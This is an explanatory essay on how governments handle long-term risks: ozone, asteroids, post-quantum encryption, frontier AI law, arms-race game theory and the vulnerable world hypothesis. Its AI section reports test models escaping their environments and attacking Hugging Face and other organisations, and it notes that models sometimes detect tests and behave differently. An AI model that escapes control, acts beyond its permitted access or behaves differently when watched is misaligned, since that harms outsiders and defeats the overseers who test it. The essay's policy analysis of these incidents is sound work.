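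Other countries needed more persuasion. The Montreal Protocol required members to stop trading CFCs with non-members and to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, which made staying out more expensive. China and India, which planned to make millions of refrigerators, would not join without financial help. In 1990 richer members set up a fund for poorer ones, with $160 million over three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. Both soon did, and every country has now ratified the treaty.

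The ozone treaty's members have almost always worked by consensus, the practice that has held back the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's UN office, warned that a contested committee seat might lead to the first vote in the treaty's history. Consensus can evidently work when few members want to obstruct. The treaty also lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits if consensus fails, which gives a lone objector less power.

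### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 scientific assessment, which found that if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

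The 2026 Antarctic ozone hole was the seventh largest since satellite measurements began in 1979. Scientists attribute its size to unusually strong polar winds, and CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026) reports that it would have been larger without the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals.

A more lasting problem is that the treaty still lets companies make ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that this exemption is slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay at up to a decade, including the effect of space debris.

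Governments have also become less willing to pay. In November 2026 they agreed that the fund would have $695 million for 2027 to 2029, almost half of it left over from earlier years. The treaty's own experts had estimated that it needed $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion, according to the trade publication Refindustry. Members also could not agree on how to add monitoring stations, although Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery. In 2018 scientists used measurements from such stations to discover that someone was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

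### Finding asteroids before they hit

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could darken the sky and ruin harvests around the world. In July 1994 astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. Members of Congress pressed NASA to look for objects that might hit the Earth. In 1998 NASA accepted a target of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects wider than a kilometre within ten years, and it met the target about three years late.

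Searching for asteroids can lower the estimated risk of an impact even if none is deflected. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance that an asteroid one to ten kilometres wide will hit the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of these asteroids, and none of those is on course to hit us in the next hundred years. The remaining danger comes from the undiscovered 5 per cent, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 120,000.

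In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide by the end of 2020. Astronomers had found only about 40 per cent by then, and fewer than half by 2025. Congress had not provided enough money. NASA spent about $4 million on the search in 2009. The search budget had reached $20 million by 2012, and it doubled by 2014, after a small asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people.

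NASA has also tested a defence, at a cost of about $325 million. On 26 September 2022 it crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 150 metres wide that circles a larger one. The impact shortened each orbit by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. But an asteroid a kilometre wide would be roughly 300 times as heavy, so the same spacecraft would change its speed far less. Deflecting one would take a much bigger push or many years of warning.

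### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Much of the encryption that protects websites is safe only because ordinary computers take far too long to factor very large numbers or solve similar problems. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve these problems quickly. Nobody has yet built one large enough. But spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a machine exists, so replacing the encryption then would be too late to protect those messages.

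The cryptographer Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Suppose data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and a suitable quantum computer is *z* years away. Some secrets will leak if

*x* + *y* > *z*

If the three figures are 10, 15 and 20, a government that starts today is already five years late.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards for American civilian agencies, asked for replacements in December 2016. Cryptographers around the world submitted designs and tried to break each other's. In 2022 a researcher broke one of the finalists in a weekend on a laptop. NIST issued its first three standards in August 2024: ML-KEM, which lets two computers establish a shared secret key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, which provide digital signatures. In 2025 it chose a backup for ML-KEM that uses different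 mathematics. Its draft timetable would retire the old methods between 2030 and 2035. The White House estimated in 2024 that the switch would cost federal agencies about $7.1 billion.

Then a threat came from AI instead of quantum computers. On 2 December 2026 American officials announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption already in use, but said these were not "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses did not affect the new standards. Because NIST had started early, officials could tell organisations to switch to them sooner. If NIST had started in December 2026 and worked at the same pace, it would not have issued a standard until 2034.

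Other findings raised doubts about the replacements. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems related to the ones ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. Dille and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption*, describe the results as theoretical and no threat to current systems. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards, but called for a faster transition and a review of earlier projections. A panel of cryptographers agreed that the attack does not break the standards but expected it to improve. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the government's urgency because the algorithms are relatively new. Using old and new encryption together partly addresses this concern, since an attacker would have to break both.

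The government has been less open about the weaknesses than it was about choosing the standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) criticises officials for not naming the affected encryption and notes a report that the National Security Agency (NSA) has halted the AI companies' cryptographic research. Naming the encryption might help attackers, but until it is named, organisations can't tell which systems to fix first. The NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it has a conflict of interest much like the old Atomic Energy Commission's. In 2006 NIST approved a random-number generator that the NSA appears to have deliberately weakened, and withdrew it only in 2014.

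### Which conditions mattered?

The table compares the three cases on five conditions that might explain early action.

| Condition | Ozone | Asteroids | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable threat | Yes | Yes | Partly: the date is unknown |
| Cheap substitute or defence | Yes, for most uses | Yes | Cheap to run, slow to install |
| Few producers | Yes | Not relevant | Only in part |
| Industry gains from a common rule | Yes, from about 1986 | Not relevant | Yes |
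| Agency with a standing mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ozone treaty was easier to negotiate and police because there were few producers, but that can't be essential, since governments also acted early on encryption, which is built into billions of devices. However, a few companies, such as Google and Apple, can update many of those devices at once.

The standing mandate is the only condition that clearly holds in all three cases. In the ozone case, a 1977 law required the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate threats to the stratosphere, and an environmental group sued in 1984 to make it do so. But a mandate is not enough, since Britain's pandemic planners and Japan's nuclear regulator also had one.

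The more successful agencies also did work that outsiders could check. Anyone can compare NASA's count of asteroids with its target, and cryptographers can try to break a published algorithm. Britain's untested pandemic strategy and the unpublished American reviews of risky experiments gave outsiders much less to check.

No powerful group stood to lose much, either. No company profits from asteroids, DuPont could sell substitutes, and technology companies need common standards so that their products work together. States had little military reason to keep CFCs, whereas military rivalry gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to keep biological weapons. Encryption is a partial exception, because intelligence agencies benefit when other countries' codes are weak.

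### Do engineered pathogens and AI fit?

Engineered pathogens as a whole meet few of the conditions. Thousands of laboratories work with microbes, nobody knows how often dangerous ones escape, and the American agencies that oversee the riskiest research often also fund it.

Synthetic DNA is more promising. Relatively few companies make most of the DNA that laboratories order, and screening an order costs little compared with a pandemic. A company that screens carefully bears a cost that careless rivals avoid, so it has the same reason DuPont had to want a rule that binds everyone. Having few suppliers may not remain an advantage, because small machines would let laboratories make DNA themselves.

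Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable AI models, and they depend on even fewer makers of advanced chips. But once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone with enough computing power can copy and run the model. Testers can measure what a model can do, but no accepted method turns the results into a probability of catastrophe.

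The biggest difference between AI and CFCs is that AI has no cheap substitute. A new refrigerant cools food as well as the old one, but a company that holds back its most capable model has nothing equivalent to sell. Governments also want powerful AI for their armed forces and economies. The closest substitute is safety methods that make models more reliable as well as less dangerous, because customers would pay for the added reliability. Companies disagree about whether they would gain from common rules, as their spending in the 2026 elections showed. Government bodies that test AI are also new.

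### Are these just the successes?

These three cases were chosen because they went well, so they can't show how often governments act early. They may also be the easiest cases rather than the most important. Ord puts the existential risk over the next century at about 1 in a million from asteroids and comets, and about 1 in 10 from AI. If he is even roughly right, governments have done some of their best work on one of the smallest existential risks.

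Leaded petrol met several of the same conditions and still went badly. Doctors knew that lead was poisonous, only a few companies made the additive, and engineers knew that alcohol could do the same job. After workers died making the additive in 1924, American officials investigated but let sales resume. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021. DuPont, one of the original manufacturers, could profit from a patented additive but not from ordinary alcohol, so it had no reason to want the change. This suggests that an industry's incentives matter more than the number of producers.

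These successes show that governments sometimes act before a disaster forces them to, but luck also played a part. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, a catastrophic ozone hole might have covered the whole world by the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to explain it.

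## How are governments handling frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as the newest ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To protect people from a dangerous model, a government must be able to find out what the model can do, understand the findings, and stop it. By December 2026 American and British officials could test many leading models before release, but only because the companies let them. The European Union had the legal power to demand access to a model and take it off the market, but had not yet opened a formal investigation.

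### What is in force?

| Place | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act rules on general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| United States | Federal testing framework | Finished in August 2026, voluntary and unpublished |
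| United States | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft |
| United States | FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July 2026, not passed |
| United States | Senate negotiators' draft | Unpublished, not passed |
| Britain | AI Security Institute | Tests models by agreement, cannot compel companies |
| China | Rules on public AI services | In force since August 2023 |

California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train very large models. They must publish a plan for limiting catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must also report certain safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. New York's law is similar but will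 give companies only 72 hours to report. Neither state can test a model itself or block its release. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.005% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion.

The Illinois legislature also passed a frontier safety bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The federal government has tried to discourage such laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws they judged too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's is still in force. But the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. That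 law has little to do with catastrophes, but legislators who propose safety laws must now consider the risk of a federal lawsuit.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million.

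In May 2026 European legislators agreed to postpone duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay does not affect the rules on general-purpose models, but it suggests that the EU will extend deadlines when industry and governments complain that they aren't ready.

China was the first of these governments to introduce binding rules for chatbots. A company must usually pass a security assessment and register its chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public, so regulators can keep a model off the market. But regulators look mainly for forbidden political content, discrimination and violations of privacy or copyright. The rules also don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. A national framework published in September 2025 discusses the loss of human control over AI, but companies do not have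 to follow it.

### Finding out what models can do

In 2023, Britain set up the first government body for testing frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of more than thirty models. The institute's experts got around the safeguards of every system they tried to break. The time they needed rose from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. These results are good evidence that a government can hire people who find flaws companies have missed, and that companies can use what they learn. But a company may refuse access or grant too little time, and the institute cannot make it fix what the testers find.

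The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let its predecessor test their models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI made a similar agreement, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

On 2 June Trump ordered officials to design a second testing system, for models that could help with cyberattacks. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop secret tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A company may then choose to give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing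 before release, although the Commerce Department's agreements came a month earlier.

An earlier version of the order allowed 90 days instead of 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the change a victory for the industry. The change moved policy in the direction companies wanted, but that alone doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture. Tests might find most of a model's dangerous abilities in 30 days, but nobody outside the government can check, because the tests are secret.

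The White House finished its AI framework on time and then declined to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. An official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

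Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since a company could train its model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. Hiding the rest of the framework is much harder to justify, because outsiders cannot tell whether a powerful new AI model should have gone through the federal review, or whether it did. Three large companies also saw rules that may apply to their competitors before the competitors did.

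*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports leaked details of the framework from three people, who said it would leave out models whose weights anyone can download. These models are less capable than the best American ones, so testing those first makes sense. But if a tested model turns out to be dangerous and a downloadable one reaches the same level, say, nine months later, the test has given the government nine months to prepare before copies spread that nobody can recall. A voluntary American framework could not bind Chinese developers, though officials could still download their models and test them.

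### Understanding the results

Tests can easily underestimate what an AI model can do, because its performance depends on the tools, instructions and computing time it receives. After release, users may find a combination that works better than the one tested. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Failing to show a dangerous capability in a test is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than showing one is evidence that it is dangerous.

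Tests can also raise false alarms. Suppose 10 out of 200 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It will flag 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones. If officials blocked every flagged model, about two-thirds of the models they blocked would be safe, and one dangerous model would still get through. Officials need experts who can investigate further before they decide, and a few weeks may not be enough.

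Nobody has settled whether these experts should work for governments or for private auditors. Government testers have less reason to please a company, but governments pay less and hire slowly. Private auditors could grow faster, but an auditor that depends on AI companies for income has a reason to be lenient, as the agencies that rated mortgage investments had before the 2008 financial crisis. Bills in Congress reflect the same disagreement.

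### What Congress has considered

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would make companies with revenue above $500 million publish safety plans much like those California requires. The plans would also have to cover dangers from models that a company uses only internally, including the danger that a model gets around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

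For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" because states could no longer respond to new dangers. Trahan's office answered that the federal government could set these standards better and that state attorneys general could still enforce them.

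For catastrophic risk, the exchange might be worthwhile. The new federal duties would resemble California's, but they would apply nationwide and carry much larger penalties. The main drawback would be losing the chance to add rules during those three years, which would be serious if Congress then failed to update its own law.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would receive incident reports and license private organisations to check companies' safety work (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The under secretary would have 180 days to write rules on what safety plans must contain and how to oversee the private checkers. The June draft also provided for such checkers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial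 Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office.

The new bill improved on the draft in some ways. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, praised its stronger audits and narrower limits on state laws. But the bill would still displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and it left out the draft's protections for whistleblowers, so an employee could lose their job for reporting a danger to the new under secretary. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced.

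Senators have discussed a stronger measure. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises the terms that aides and others described to Reuters. Companies with the most advanced models would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Under one version, the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

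Of these proposals, only this one would clearly let the federal government stop a dangerous model. Trump's June order rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out. A president might try emergency or export powers instead, but Congress did not write those for this purpose, and a company would probably sue.

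Senate negotiations on AI safety stalled shortly before the election. In late September, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar said there would be no committee vote before November (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said the earliest chance for one would be the session after the election. Klobuchar wanted government experts to test the models. Two other senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, had meanwhile asked for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

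### When test models broke into other companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) briefly describes both cases. They are a useful test of governments because they harmed outsiders without causing a catastrophe.

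The public learned about the break-ins from the companies that had built the models. Officials would have found it hard to discover them independently, since the break-ins began in private tests that no government was supervising. American law may not have required a report. Under SB 53, a company must report a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It must also report a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody would probably not count unless it involved such deception. The FRONTIER Act's list of reportable incidents includes loss of control, and the summary from Trahan's office mentions no requirement that anyone be injured.

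The table shows the main official steps after OpenAI's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Time since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | A few days |
| 4 August | White House discusses its testing framework with companies | About 2 weeks |
| 29 September | Trump and technology executives sign a voluntary accord | About 10 weeks |
| By mid-October | European Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic for information | About 12 weeks |
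| Early December | Commission reportedly prepares formal investigations | More than 19 weeks |

The American government was slower than the early dates suggest. Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft in June, and Trump's order had already set the framework's deadline. But the incident did give the bill's supporters an argument. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, said in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such an incident should not "stay behind closed doors".

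The September accord was a more direct response. The companies promised to prevent their AI tools from entering other systems in unintended ways and to let independent auditors assess whether the tools work as their designers intended. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump compared the agreement to a constitution and said he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that breaks it risks embarrassment but no fine. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) describes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

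The accord's promise of outside audits could matter if the auditors publish what they find. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that in August lawmakers had criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The accord did little to address this criticism because it did not specify who would investigate the next break-in.

The European Commission has stronger powers but may be unable to use them, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disputed the law's reach. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the break-ins might still count as a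 failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and it may not decide until January whether to open formal proceedings.

The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which in the AI Act means tests that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory to collect data. These models did reach the real world, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have meant them to attack anyone, so the exemption may still apply. If the lawyers are right, the strictest AI law in force outside China does not cover a dangerous model until it is close to being sold.

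Controlling model releases would not have prevented these break-ins, because the models did the damage during testing. To prevent another, a government would need rules for how companies test powerful models, inspectors to check compliance, and authority to suspend a test. The draft Great American AI Act came closest to this because it covered internal use, but it relied on companies to write their own plans.

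### Has the law fallen dangerously behind?

Governments have moved faster on frontier AI than they did on earlier technologies. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but Congress did not pass a general national law on car safety until 1966. American nuclear power had no separate safety regulator for its first twenty years. Eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and California passed SB 53 in 2025. In 2026, the FRONTIER Act went from a public draft to a bill in seven weeks.

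But AI has also changed much faster than cars or reactors did. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it grew nearly eightyfold in the 44 months between the release of ChatGPT and the start of the EU's enforcement powers. A law that takes three years may therefore regulate models very different from those its drafters knew. METR's measure covers only software tasks and is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, but the ability to work for a long time without help lets a model carry out a complicated attack.

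The speed of change is also an argument against regulating early. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them after ChatGPT showed that one model could serve thousands of uses. The Act also presumes that a model is especially risky if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Since then, developers have learned to improve models by letting them reason for longer before they answer, which doesn't count toward the training total. Rules based on the uses people had in mind in 2021 would have largely missed models that break into companies during tests.

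This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against other kinds of rules. Lawmakers can require companies to report serious incidents without knowing what kind will happen, provided the definition is broad. They also don't need to know this to give inspectors the right to see a model, or to let regulators suspend its use for a few weeks while experts investigate. California's lawmakers foresaw in 2025 that companies might lose control of a model. SB 53 did not clearly cover the break-ins because it included the condition that somebody be hurt, which lawmakers could have left out without knowing anything more about the technology.

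A power to suspend models also has drawbacks. On the invented figures above, most suspensions would delay a safe product, and some of the delayed models could have helped doctors or defended computers in the meantime. Keeping each suspension short and allowing a quick appeal to a court would reduce the harm from delay, and the Senate draft already includes a court appeal. Officials might also use the power to punish a company they disliked, so the law should make them publish their reasons.

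The voluntary measures have worked better than a critic might have expected. Leading companies have given governments access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed embarrassing incidents. But these companies knew they were under scrutiny and wanted to avoid stricter rules. A company losing to its rivals, or one that had found a much worse problem, would have more reason to keep quiet.

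If Congress passes no AI laws, judges may end up making the rules. Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI* reports that the chief judge of a federal court in California asked at a meeting of lawyers whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave AI to the courts. Courts can order a company to pay for harm its model has done, and the threat of large payments may make companies more careful. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat stops growing once the damage is enough to bankrupt it, which is far less than the harm of an existential catastrophe.

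The delay in Congress came despite public concern about AI. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 per cent said it would be good to slow AI development. The senators agreed that the danger was real but disagreed about who should run the tests. Companies had strong reasons to lobby on that question, and few voters were likely to follow it. The approaching election also left little time to settle it.

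Executive action is faster than legislation but easier to undo. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Biden issued an executive order requiring companies to give the federal government information about their frontier models. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and seventeen months later asked companies to provide some of the same kind of information voluntarily.

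## Are governments themselves a source of existential risk?

Some critics argue that states deliberately create the worst dangers, which is a more serious charge than being slow to regulate AI. States built the nuclear arsenals, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons on a huge scale after promising not to. If these critics are right, more far-sighted leaders would not be enough, because they can still want the most powerful weapons.

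The atomic bomb is an example. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that such a bomb might be possible. As Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the American government responded by building one as fast as it could. Many of the scientists took part because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany's defeat. Most of them wanted international control of nuclear energy, but by then they had little say. The government spent about $2 billion over several years on a weapon that might not have worked, so political short-termism doesn't explain any of this.

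### Why two states might race

A simple game shows how two states can end up in a race that neither wants. Each decides whether to pause work on a dangerous technology or race to build it. The table shows both states' payoffs for each outcome, with state A's first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pausing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. Promising to pause doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

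Patience can help if the states face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each state pauses until the other races, and then races forever. A state that breaks the pause gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so it will keep pausing if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But patience helps in this way only if there are later rounds. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, describes the prize in the AI race between the United States and China as an advantage that rivals could not match. A permanent lead is worth most to a government that cares about the distant future, so patience could make such a race worse.

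The incentives change if racing also endangers the racer, perhaps because a hurried AI project might lose control of its system. For example, racing alone might now be worth only 2, and racing together might be worth 1.5 to each side.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too. If B races, A still does better by racing, because pausing would leave it behind. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if each state trusts the other, but so is a race if neither does. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, it should pause when

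3*p* + (1 − *p*) > 2*p* + 1.5(1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is more than one-third.

Inspections have to reassure each state that the other is pausing. They also have to deter cheating, unless racing endangers the racer. Suppose inspectors have a probability *q* of discovering a secret project early enough for the other state to start racing too. A state that cheats then has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *q*) + 2*q*. Pausing would give it 3, so cheating is worse only if *q* is more than one-half.

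The worse a state's leaders think a catastrophe would be, the less risk they will accept before they stop racing. Suppose racing while a rival pauses is worth 4 unless it causes a catastrophe. If leaders value a catastrophe at 0, only slightly worse than losing the race, they will race unless the risk is above 25 per cent. If they value it at −96, they will stop once the risk is above 1 per cent. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten years to settle the question. He thinks they might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would not wait.

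Chatham House thinks a verified agreement on AI is unlikely. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods, and the United States sees no reason to restrict its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. The institute thinks serious international rules may come only after a crisis. That forecast is reasonable if leaders mainly fear losing the race. If they came to fear their own AI systems as well, much weaker inspections might be enough for an agreement.

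### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at governing itself. Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of the world's people die or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade, which is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe.

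Bostrom calls the world's present state the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. The table shows the four kinds of vulnerability he describes.

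| Vulnerability | Example | What might protect the world |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made of glass, metal and a battery | Intensive policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by causing it | A first strike that prevents retaliation | Strong global governance |
| Many people each do a little harm | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
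| Nobody foresees the danger | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | More caution, if everyone adopts it |

The policing Bostrom has in mind goes far beyond anything that exists. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious, who can send a drone or the police. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

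*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critical essay, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. But even one in a million would be about 8,000 people, and a single one might be enough to start a pandemic. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups. This objection is stronger because the case for universal surveillance depends on that trend. Bostrom himself considers the hypothesis unproven, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

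Surveillance would also do little about races between states. Bostrom suggests it might help inspectors verify a treaty, but thinks it could equally well make conflict worse. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

### Could the protection become a tyranny?

A government that could watch everyone, or overrule every other state, could also abuse that power permanently. The economist Bryan Caplan has long argued that this danger deserves more attention. In a 2005 Econlib post, he wrote that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. A totalitarian world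 government might last longer, because no foreign country could defeat it or show its subjects a better way to live.

On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more, though he admitted that the number involves guesswork. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5 per cent a century, far below Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for AI. But Caplan's figure averages over all possible futures, including those in which no world government ever forms. The chance of tyranny would be higher in a world that had created a world government to prevent catastrophes, and Caplan warns that doing so could lead to something worse.

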